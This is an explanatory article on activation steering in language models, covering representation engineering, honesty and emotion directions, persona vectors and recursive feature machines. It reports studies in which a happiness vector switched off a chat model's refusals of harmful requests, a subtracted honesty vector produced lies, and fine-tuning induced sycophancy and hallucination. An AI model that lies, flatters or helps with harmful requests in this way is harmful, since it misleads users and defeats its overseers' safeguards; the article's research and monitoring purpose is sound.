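# Finding and steering internal directions for honesty, happiness and anger in language models

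## What it means to adjust a trait inside a language model

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by changing the numbers it computes as it generates text. A researcher picks a trait, such as honesty, happiness or anger, finds a pattern in those numbers that varies with the trait, and shifts the numbers along that pattern. The model's weights, which are the fixed values produced by training, stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, while prompting changes only the input text.

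Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers on representation engineering in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They describe a process with two steps, in which researchers identify how a model represents a concept and then use that knowledge to control the model. For honesty, researchers might prompt a model to be honest in some cases and to lie in others, record its internal numbers in both, and subtract one set from the other. The difference is a candidate for how the model represents honesty, and they can use it to steer later answers.

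### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and then turns the final list for the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The list computed at one layer for one token is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early steering work, an activation is 1,600 numbers long.

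Almost all current language models are transformers. A standard transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the activation it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting list plus everything the earlier layers have added. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it.

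Steering depends on this additive design. A vector that a researcher adds halfway through the layers enters the stream in the same way as a layer's own output, and it stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do clear out what earlier ones wrote. The formula above also leaves out a rescaling step before each layer takes its input. Because of this step, a very large added vector makes everything else in that input relatively small, including what the model had computed about the prompt.

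### Directions, projection and the basic operation

An activation of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space with 1,600 axes. A direction is a vector in that space, and steering relies on the claim that moving along certain directions corresponds to more or less of some trait. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends that way. If the direction has length 1, the projection is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

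Three numbers are enough to see how it goes. Suppose an activation is h = (1, 2, 5), and that somebody has found a direction for happiness, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The projection is

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 2.2

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. With α = 3, the new activation is (1, 2, 5) + (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (2.8, 4.4, 5), and its projection onto v is 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 5.2. Because v has length 1, the projection rises by α, which is 3 here. A negative α would lower it.

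The effect of a push of 3 depends on the length of the activation. This activation has a length of about 5.5, so the push is a little over half of that. In a model whose activations had length 100, the same push would have little effect. Researchers therefore often state the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length.

The same addition shows how side effects arise. Suppose the model also has a direction for politeness, (0, 1, 0). The projection onto it rises from 2 to 4.4 because the politeness direction overlaps with v. The projection onto a direction at right angles to v, such as (0, 0, 1), doesn't change. The arithmetic guarantees only the new projections. We need experiments to find out how the change affects the later layers and whether the text becomes any happier.

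### Neurons, directions and sparse features

People often describe steering as turning a dial, and they use the word for three different things.

A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward network. It computes a weighted sum of the activation, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a vector fixed during training to the residual stream, in proportion to the function's output. Turning up a neuron therefore adds more of that vector.

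A direction can combine small contributions from thousands of neurons. The researcher chooses it, usually by comparing examples that have the trait with examples that lack it.

A sparse feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry has a direction and an activity level, which is zero on most text. Researchers can train the autoencoder without naming a trait first, but they then have to work out what each entry responds to.

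In all three cases, the intervention adds a vector. The second and third are useful alternatives to adjusting single neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Increasing that neuron's activation to get more cities would also produce more dates and code.

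The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced this effect in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained the networks to compress made-up data with 20 features of varying importance into 5 numbers and then recover the features. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a simple nonlinearity at its output did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Overlap causes less interference when features are rarely active at the same time.

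This proves that superposition can happen, though in networks far simpler than a language model. Polysemantic neurons alone are not proof of superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise, including one in which the features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also treat superposition in large models as an unproven hypothesis.

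Using directions instead of neurons does not remove the problem of overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction computed from a limited set of examples can pick up other factors that happened to accompany the trait. If all the happy examples are also informal, the "happiness" vector will partly represent informality.

### The linear representation hypothesis

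The assumption that a trait has a direction is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space, the projection onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The idea grew out of work on word vectors, where the vector for "king" plus a male-to-female vector was close to the vector for "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

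The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents every feature it uses as a direction, is false. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which suits a repeating sequence. Adding the same vector repeatedly moves in a straight line rather than around the circle, so no single vector could stand for "one day later".

The weak form covers only some features. There is plenty of evidence for it, but Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. They want each claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. An experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why this matters. Researchers tried to read the state of the board from the model's activations with a linear probe, a simple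 classifier that looks for a direction. The probe was only 62 to 75 per cent accurate when trained to tell black pieces from white ones, but 99 per cent accurate when trained to tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not thought of at first.

According to the survey, a probe can read a trait from the activations even if the model does not use that information to produce its output. Steering tests whether the model uses it by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output, so a successful steering experiment is better evidence of use than an accurate probe.

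A single direction may approximate honesty or anger well or poorly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The effects varied from one input to the next and were unreliable for many behaviours. Braun argues that steering fails where a single direction poorly fits how the model represents the behaviour.

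### Activation Addition

The simplest real example is Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). Researchers had already added a "smile" vector to image-generating networks to make faces smile, and in 2022 others had steered a language model with vectors that they found by optimising each one separately. Activation Addition needs no optimisation, because it gets a vector by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another.

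Researchers ran GPT-2-XL on the word "Love" and then on "Hate", each time recording the residual stream just before a chosen layer. They subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording and multiplied the difference by a chosen strength. Then they gave the model the prompt "I hate you because" and added the result to the stream at the beginning of the prompt. Without steering, the model continued, "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With steering, it continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

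Adding the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" before layer 20, at a strength of 10, turned a mild remark beginning "I think you're" into obscene abuse. The researchers tested whether this merely had the effect of inserting the word "Anger" into the prompt. They took the two words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, and added the difference at layer 20 instead. The anger mostly disappeared. Vectors recorded two layers later restored much of it, though less consistently. So the useful part of the vector is something the model's layers compute from the word.

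Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did not work, and at one setting the model still insulted the reader. This may be because the activations for "Love" contain much that any short prompt would produce, which the subtraction cancels. A vector for talking about weddings, at a strength of 100, made the model write broken sentences. Turner and colleagues also selected their showcase examples, printing the most striking of three attempts for each and leaving out one of twelve vectors because its results were dull.

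Their larger tests had less impressive results. They asked Llama 3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, to continue negative film reviews, and counted how often the continuation was positive. Steering raised that share from 42 to 67 per cent, but it also made the text clearly less fluent, raising a standard measure of disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2. On a test of toxic language, steering lowered the same model's average score only slightly, from an already low 0.114 to 0.108.

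### What the scores measure

Every result in that study is a measurement of text. For weddings, the researchers counted wedding-related words. For sentiment and toxicity, they used classifiers built for the purpose. To test steering towards other topics, they used GPT-3.5 to classify outputs as on or off topic, with 100 outputs from the unsteered model and 100 steered towards each topic. Steering raised the share of on-topic outputs by 5 to 20 per cent for every topic except art.

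GPT-3.5 served there as an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of another. LLM judges cost little to run and can rate qualities that word counts miss, such as anger or coherence. But their scores can be wrong. If a judge gives high joy scores to any text with exclamation marks, a vector that only adds exclamation marks will appear to work, so it makes sense to check a sample of the scores by hand. When a model can also take actions, such as sending an email or running code, researchers can record those actions, which need less interpretation than text.

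None of these measurements is evidence for or against the model having feelings. A model trained to predict human writing has to track whether a passage is cheerful or furious, because that affects which words come next. We would therefore expect it to have a direction for happiness, and to write happier text when someone adds that direction, whether or not it has feelings. A high projection onto the happiness direction is also equally likely either way, even though that number comes from inside the model.

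## Finding a direction from pairs of contrasting prompts

Activation Addition takes its vector from a single pair of prompts, so anything else that differs between "Love" and "Hate" ends up in the vector too. Using many pairs reduces this problem, because accidental differences change from pair to pair while the trait stays the same. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which gave the field its name, turned this idea into a general method and applied it to honesty, happiness, anger, fairness, power-seeking and other concepts. The experiments mostly used Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Vicuna, another open model. Stronger models have since replaced these, but researchers still use the method.

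The method involves designing pairs of contrasting prompts, recording the model's activations, and fitting a direction to them. Zou and colleagues named it linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with a brain scan.

### Designing the prompts

The design of the prompts depends on whether the trait is something the model can recognise in a text (a "concept", in the paper's terms) or something the model does (a "function").

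For a concept such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues collect texts that vary in it and put each one into a template. The template begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", then gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The next word has to be a judgement of truthfulness, so the model's activations at that point should contain that judgement. The emotion template begins "Consider the happiness in the following scenario", and anger, fear or another emotion can replace happiness. In a test on pairs of more and less pleasant scenarios, accuracy fell sharply when the scenarios were given without a template.

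To study a function such as lying, researchers begin the model's reply with the same true statement after two different instructions. One instruction is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other has "a dishonest person" instead. Since the words of the reply are identical, any difference between the activations on those words must come from the instruction. That difference could represent honesty, but it could also partly represent the idea of playing a disreputable character.

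### Choosing the tokens

A prompt of 40 tokens produces 40 activations at every layer, and they do not all hold the same information. For concepts, the researchers by default use the activation at the last token of the template, just before the model would give its judgement. For functions, they use every token of the reply, because a model that is lying has to keep lying at each word. They cut the reply off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and record the final activation each time, so one short statement gives many pairs.

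The last token is not always the best place to read a concept. Zou and colleagues added a misleading hint to the prompt, in which the user suggested a random level of truthfulness for the answer. With the 7B model, the hint lowered accuracy on a truthfulness test from 53.9 to 37.9 per cent when they read from the last token, but only from 52.4 to 51.8 per cent when they read from a token inside the word "truthfulness" in the template.

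### Principal components and differences of means

In the third step, Zou and colleagues turn the recordings into a direction. They subtract one activation in each pair from the other, then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. They call this direction, the first principal component, a reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

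The obvious alternative is to average the activations with the trait, average those without it, and subtract. A small made-up example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, and that the first rises with honesty and the second with formality. In four pairs, the honest activation minus the dishonest one gives

(2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, −1)

The difference of means is the average of these, (2, 0). The accidental differences in formality cancel, which leaves only honesty.

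Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average from every point. Here that leaves (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). The honesty coordinate is now zero because it was the same for every pair. All the variation is in formality, so the first principal component is (0, 1).

Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing every second subtraction for functions. The four differences become

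(2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1), (−2, 1)

Now the average is (0, 0), so subtracting it removes nothing. The average square is 4 for honesty and 1 for formality, and the first principal component is (1, 0), which is the direction we wanted. For concepts, the texts have no labels and the order of subtraction is arbitrary, so the signs are already mixed.

The fix fails when the pairs differ more in formality than in honesty. With differences of (2, 3), (2, 3), (2, −3) and (2, −3), the difference of means would still be (2, 0). But after the reversals, the average square would be 4 for honesty and 9 for formality, so the principal component would be (0, 1) and we would label a formality vector "honesty". If the honest examples are always the more formal ones, as with four differences of (2, 1), both methods give a direction that mixes honesty and formality.

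A principal component also has no natural sign or size. In the example, (−1, 0) is as good an answer as (1, 0), so the researchers need a few labelled examples to tell which end corresponds to honesty. The difference of means has a sign, and its length is the distance between the two groups' means.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the average difference is the best single vector for moving each activation without the trait close to its partner with the trait, measured by squared distance. The proof concerns distances between activations and does not guarantee better text, but the mean also did better in their experiments. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, and the mean beat the principal component on all seven. Accuracy was 90 against 64 per cent for refusal, and 62 against 56 per cent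 for wealth-seeking.

These gaps may exaggerate the weakness of the 2023 method. Im and Li's formula for it omits the sign reversals, and they object that it breaks down when all the differences are identical. With the reversals, it would find the right direction in that case.

Both methods remain in use. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) used about 4,000 pairs, half of them reversed, to search for a direction between slow and fast reasoning. *Dialz* (2025), a software toolkit for steering, computes principal components by default and offers the mean as an option, while *Selective Steering* (2026) describes the difference of means as the most established method. The mean also has the practical advantage that the two groups of examples don't need to be paired, as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) points out.

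### Reading truthfulness from activations

The researchers score a new text by computing its projection onto the reading vector. Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version they used, the model must pick the one correct answer from a list.

Zou and colleagues compared three ways of picking an answer. Standard scoring takes the answer the model assigns the highest probability. The second method prompts the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The third takes the answer with the highest projection onto the truthfulness direction.

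| Llama 2 chat model | Standard scoring | Prompting for a rating | Reading from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The ranges cover three sets of examples that they used to derive the direction: school science questions, a few questions and answers that the 13B model wrote, and TruthfulQA's six sample questions. These sources are very different but gave similar scores, which is good evidence that the direction does not depend on one dataset. The method needed some labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign. Results could also be unstable. With the science questions, the 13B model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over 15 trials, and its average was slightly below that of simply prompting for a rating.

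The right-hand column shows how often the researchers could pick the right answer using the model's activations, not an improvement in what the model writes. With the 70B model, they could do this up to 69.8 per cent of the time, while the model's own probabilities still favoured the right answer only 29.9 per cent of the time.

Zou and colleagues attribute much of this gap to dishonesty. They define a truthful model as one that avoids false statements and an honest model as one that asserts what it believes, and they argue that the model knowingly gives answers that conflict with its internal concept of truth. The table shows that the model had information about which answers were true, but not that it meant to deceive anybody. Standard scoring measures how likely a text is, and common misconceptions are likely text. Prompting the 70B model for a rating raised accuracy by 29 points without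 reading its activations, so most of the gap comes from asking a different question. Reading the activations added another 7 to 11 points.

### Controlling the answers

The control experiments tested whether changing the activations would raise the standard score. Telling the model in the prompt to be more truthful had not raised it. Zou and colleagues compared three of their own methods with a variant of Activation Addition.

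The simplest is to add the reading vector, which gives the same push whatever the question.

The second method computes a new vector for each input. It runs the input once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", then subtracts the second set of activations from the first to get a contrast vector. The researchers added a quarter of this vector at every third layer, beginning at layer 8 in the 7B model and layer 10 in the 13B model. Changing one layer alters what the later layers compute, so vectors calculated in advance would be out of date. The researchers therefore started with the earliest layer and recalculated each later vector after making the previous change. This takes more than three times as much computation as an ordinary answer.

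The third method, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), builds the effect of the contrast vectors into the model through fine-tuning. It attaches small trainable matrices to the attention weights and leaves the original weights fixed. For each training example, it computes a target:

target = original activation + α × contrast vector

Training then adjusts the small matrices until the model's activations on the ordinary prompt, without either instruction, are close to the target. Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and trained for only 40 to 80 steps, on general instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA. The matrices can then be merged into the weights, so generating answers takes almost no extra computation. Because LoRRA changes the weights, it is a kind of fine-tuning and not steering in the strict sense.

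| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation Addition (variant) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

These are standard TruthfulQA scores, so they reflect a change in the model's own probabilities. The contrast vector raised the 13B model's score by 18.1 points, compared with 6.5 for the reading vector. There are no control results for the 70B model to compare with its 69.8 per cent from reading.

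Zou and colleagues suggest that reading vectors do worse than contrast vectors because they push every input in the same direction. A contrast vector can differ between a question about history and one about medicine, and even between two possible answers to the same question, if the truthful and untruthful instructions affect them differently. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, because the reading vector was also fitted to general instructions and the contrast vector to the test question itself.

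Adding a fixed vector works poorly for some tasks. If the vector represents harmfulness, the model may start refusing harmless requests as well. Zou and colleagues tried a conditional rule, which adds the vector when the activation's projection onto it is positive and subtracts it when the projection is negative. This strengthens whatever judgement the model has already made. They tested the rule on Vicuna 13B with an automatically generated string of text that suppresses the model's refusals. Under this attack, the unmodified model refused 16 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 81 per cent with the fixed vector and 83 per cent with the conditional rule. Without the attack, the share of harmless requests the model followed fell from 94 per cent to 86 per cent with the fixed vector and 88 per cent with the conditional rule.

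### Detecting and producing lies

The truthfulness direction concerns whether a statement is correct. To study the model's own honesty, Zou and colleagues used the direction from the "honest person" and "dishonest person" prompts. In more than 90 per cent of new examples, they could use it to identify which of the two instructions the model had received.

A harder test is to detect a lie when the prompt gives the model a reason to lie but doesn't tell it to. They gave a version of Vicuna a story about a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade that was a D-. To score dishonesty at each token, they added up the projections onto the honesty direction over 20 middle layers and reversed the sign. The model first reported the D-. When the prompt added that the student couldn't risk a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the dishonesty score rose.

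The score also rose when the model only discussed lying. In the first answer, for example, it rose on the phrase "say that I did better", though the model was telling the truth and explaining why it would not lie. So the direction responds to the subject of lying as well as to lies, and a detector built on it would raise false alarms. The paper gives a few such examples and leaves a full evaluation to later work.

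Adding the honesty vector made the model give honest statements in every case tested, even when it was prompted to lie. The paper does not report how many cases there were. Subtracting the vector made the model claim that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

*The Road To Honest AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks whether adding the paper's power-seeking vector makes a model seek power or merely mention power in its answers. An independent version of the honesty experiment suggests the same worry applies there. In vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a programmer used the same pairs of instructions with about 300 simple facts, and found a vector for the small open model Mistral 7B in just over a minute. The test question was what to tell your boss when you are late for work after a party. With the honesty vector added, the model's answer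 had more to do with honesty but was no more honest. It wrote "I would be honest and explain the situation", and then apologised at length without mentioning the party.

Subtracting the direction had a clearer effect, which was very sensitive to the strength used. At a strength of −2, the model proposed telling the boss that it hadn't gone out the day before and that the sky was green, and added in brackets that it had really gone out on the moon. At −1.5, it proposed a plausible lie, that the party had been a work event.

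### Happiness and harmful requests

For emotions, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios meant to provoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust. One for anger is "Someone parks their car blocking your driveway." The scenarios avoid naming the emotion, which matters because a direction found from texts containing the word "angry" might only track the word.

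The researchers ran the scenarios through Llama 2 13B Chat and plotted the activations at each layer. The six emotions were mixed together in early layers but formed separate clusters in later ones. Some scenarios with mixed emotions, such as clearing out a workspace for retirement, formed their own clusters. The researchers then found a reading vector for each emotion. They report that these vectors classify scenarios well, but they give no accuracy figures for the language model.

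Adding an emotion's vector changed the tone of the model's replies and could also change whether it complied with harmful requests. The developers of Llama 2 had trained the chat model to refuse such requests, and without an added vector it complied with none in a set of 500. It still complied with none when the sadness vector was added, but with the happiness vector it complied with 100 per cent. In one example, the model wrote that it was thrilled to help with a request for instructions for killing someone.

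Zou and colleagues compare this with psychological studies in which people in a good mood are more likely to do what others ask. A more mundane explanation is that refusals tend to be flat or apologetic, so a strong push towards excitement may make their opening words very unlikely. Once a reply has begun with delight at being asked, the most natural continuation is to help. The apologetic reply from the model steered towards sadness fits this explanation too. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether smaller amounts of happiness raise compliance gradually, but the paper reports only one setting. Either way, the side effect is serious, because an operator who only wanted a cheerful assistant could unintentionally switch off its refusals.

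### Four kinds of evidence

A direction can predict a trait without influencing it. Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of experiment, which support progressively stronger claims.

Correlation experiments check whether the projection predicts the trait on new examples. Manipulation experiments strengthen or weaken the direction and check whether the output changes, which would be evidence of a causal effect. Termination experiments remove the direction to see whether the behaviour depends on it, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of the brain. Removing the direction means subtracting from each activation its projection multiplied by the direction. For the earlier example of the activation (1, 2, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), this leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 5), which has a projection of zero. Recovery experiments remove the trait completely and then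 put back only the direction, to see whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

For honesty, the paper's correlation evidence is the 90 per cent accuracy on held-out examples and the scores on the gradebook story, and its manipulation evidence is the induced lies and the TruthfulQA gains. For emotion, the correlation evidence is the clusters and classifications, and the manipulation evidence is the changes in tone and compliance. The paper reports no termination experiment for either trait, so we do not know whether the model needs these directions to be honest or to write happily. It also reports no recovery experiment for any concept.

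The manipulation results for honesty and emotion also lack a comparison with a random vector, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way. The same paper includes such a comparison for memorised text. Llama 2 13B completed 89 per cent of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a memorisation vector derived from other quotations cut this to 48 per cent, but a shuffled version of the vector cut it only to 85 per cent. The model's score on historical dates fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 per cent.

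Zou and colleagues ran termination experiments, which remove a direction and measure the drop in accuracy, only for utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it. They compared several ways of finding the utility direction in the 13B model. Logistic regression, a standard method for training a classifier, predicted utility most accurately, but adding its direction had little or no effect on the text. A direction found from the words "Love" and "Hate" alone predicted well and changed the text when added, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. Principal components had a substantial effect in all three tests (prediction, addition and removal), and the difference of means did best overall.

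## Extracting directions for many traits automatically

Zou and colleagues designed the prompts for each kind of trait by hand and chose which tokens to read. This works for honesty and six emotions but would be slow for hundreds of traits. Two later methods remove most of the manual work. Persona vectors, developed at the AI company Anthropic, use a language model to write the prompts and then take an ordinary difference of means. Recursive feature machines use very simple prompts, but train a small predictor for each trait and extract a direction from it.

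### From a description to a persona vector

The method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts with the name of a trait and a description of it in ordinary English. For sycophancy, the description might be that the assistant flatters users insincerely and agrees with whatever they say. A language model uses the name and description to write pairs of instructions for an assistant, one to show the trait and one not to. It also writes questions that could bring out the trait, such as "What do you think of my business plan?"

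The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and an LLM judge scores each answer for the trait. A model told to be evil may refuse, and without the scores its refusal would count as an example of evil. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on answers that show the trait and on those that don't.

Zou and colleagues used identical replies for honesty, but here the model writes its own, so the researchers record its activations while it is actually flattering somebody. But the two sets of replies then also differ in wording. If the sycophantic replies are usually longer, the vector will partly represent length, and adding more questions won't fix this.

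The researchers tested the method on two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), and also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts. A model that invents a fact may not represent it as false, so we shouldn't treat the hallucination vector as a lying vector.

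Developers can also use the vectors for monitoring. The researchers wrote system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection onto the evil vector tended to be high just before the model gave an evil answer, so a developer could notice the change before the model had written anything. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the researchers openly asked for the trait in the system prompt.

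### Predicting and limiting changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic built several datasets that produce such changes. One contained mistaken answers to maths problems, and a model trained on it showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

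The researchers first tried to correct such models after training by subtracting the unwanted vector whenever the models generated text. This reduced the trait but also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge.

They then tried adding the unwanted vector during training and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering. A made-up example shows why this could work. Suppose a model's projection onto the evil vector is 2, and its outputs would fit the training data best if the projection were 5. Ordinary training would change the weights until the projection reached about 5. If the researchers add 3 units of the vector during training, the projection is already 5, so training changes the weights little in that direction. When they remove the vector, the projection goes back to 2.

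Real training is more complicated than this, but preventative steering did limit the traits, with little or no drop in MMLU scores. A developer would also want to check whether the model still learned what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, which MMLU doesn't measure.

Persona vectors can also help screen data before training starts. The researchers took LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models, and estimated from the activations how much training on each sample would increase a trait. They then trained separate models on the highest-scoring samples, the lowest-scoring samples and a random selection. Models trained on high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and models trained on low-scoring samples typically showed less.

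This held even after a language model had filtered out the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining samples didn't look like problems to a human reader either. For instance, requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. The vectors therefore contain information that a person reading the samples would miss. These results are better evidence for the vectors than the steered answers are, because they involve predicting how a model will behave after training, with no vector added during testing.

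### How a recursive feature machine finds a direction

A recursive feature machine (RFM) learns to predict from an activation whether a trait is present, then finds the direction in which changing the activation would affect the prediction most. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and a colleague described the general algorithm in *Science* in 2024. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026, applied it to language models.

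The predictor uses kernel ridge regression. To score a new activation, it measures how similar that activation is to each training example and takes a weighted sum of the similarities. The kernel is the function that computes similarity. Its value is 1 for identical activations and falls towards zero as they get further apart. The ridge penalty discourages large weights, which makes the predictor less likely to fit noise in the training data. Unlike a linear probe, this predictor can respond to a trait differently in different parts of activation space.

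The next step uses the predictor's gradient, a list of how quickly the prediction changes as each number in the activation increases. Suppose again that an activation has two numbers, the first for honesty and the second for formality, and that the gradients at two training examples are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Increasing the honesty number raises the prediction at both examples, but increasing the formality number raises it at the first and lowers it at the second.

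The method combines the gradients by turning each one into a table of the products of its entries, called an outer product, and averaging the tables. The gradient (2, 1) gives a table with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and (2, −1) gives one with rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). Their average, with rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its top eigenvector is the direction along which the squared slope of the prediction is largest on average. Here it is (1, 0), or pure honesty, where the average squared slope is 4, compared with 1 for formality.

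The method is recursive because it then uses the AGOP to redefine similarity and trains the predictor again. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, give formulas equivalent to these:

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x), where α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

new M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

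Here x₁ to xₙ are the training activations, and y lists their labels, normally 1 if the trait is present and 0 if it isn't. In the formula for the weights α, K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training activations. L controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, λ is the strength of the ridge penalty, and ∇f is the gradient of f.

M starts as the identity matrix I, which gives ordinary distance. After one round of the example above, M has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). A difference of 1 in honesty now counts as a distance of 2, while the same difference in formality still counts as 1, so the next predictor is more sensitive to honesty. After several rounds, the researchers use the top eigenvector of M as the steering vector. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) instead describes using the top eigenvector from the round with the best predictor.

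The eigenvector, like a principal component, has no natural sign, so the researchers choose the sign that makes projections increase with the labels. They repeat the procedure at each layer and steer by adding each layer's own vector.

Unlike principal component analysis, an RFM gives little weight to formality if formality doesn't help distinguish the two groups, even if it varies a lot across the examples. But if every honest example is also formal, an RFM will mix honesty with formality, as the other methods do.

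### Testing 512 concepts

The Science study covered 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists the classes as fears (of marriage or buttons, for instance), kinds of expert, moods such as "boastful" and "detachedly amused", favourite locations, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. Finding a concept and steering towards it took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. At that rate, all 512 concepts would take less than nine hours.

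The prompts are easy to produce in bulk. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who reused the training data, describe 400 general statements such as "Truth is objective", each with a request for the model's thoughts on it. Half of the prompts begin with an extra sentence, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." The researchers only need to change that sentence to switch to another concept. The model doesn't need to write any answers, because the researchers record its activations at the end of the prompt.

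To test the vectors, the researchers asked a steered model five questions for each concept, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed the concept. They tried six steering strengths on each question, and the question passed if one strength gave a convincing answer, even if the other five gave nonsense or had no effect. These scores are generous, because a user would have to choose one strength in advance.

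Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with several ways of finding the vector, and varied the token at which they recorded the activations. Every prompt in the model's chat format ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The original study used the marker that closes the header. They also tried choosing, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attended most strongly to the added sentence.

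| Class | RFM, original token | Difference of means, original token | RFM, token chosen by attention | Difference of means, token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 5.9% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Locations | 20.0% | 15.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% |
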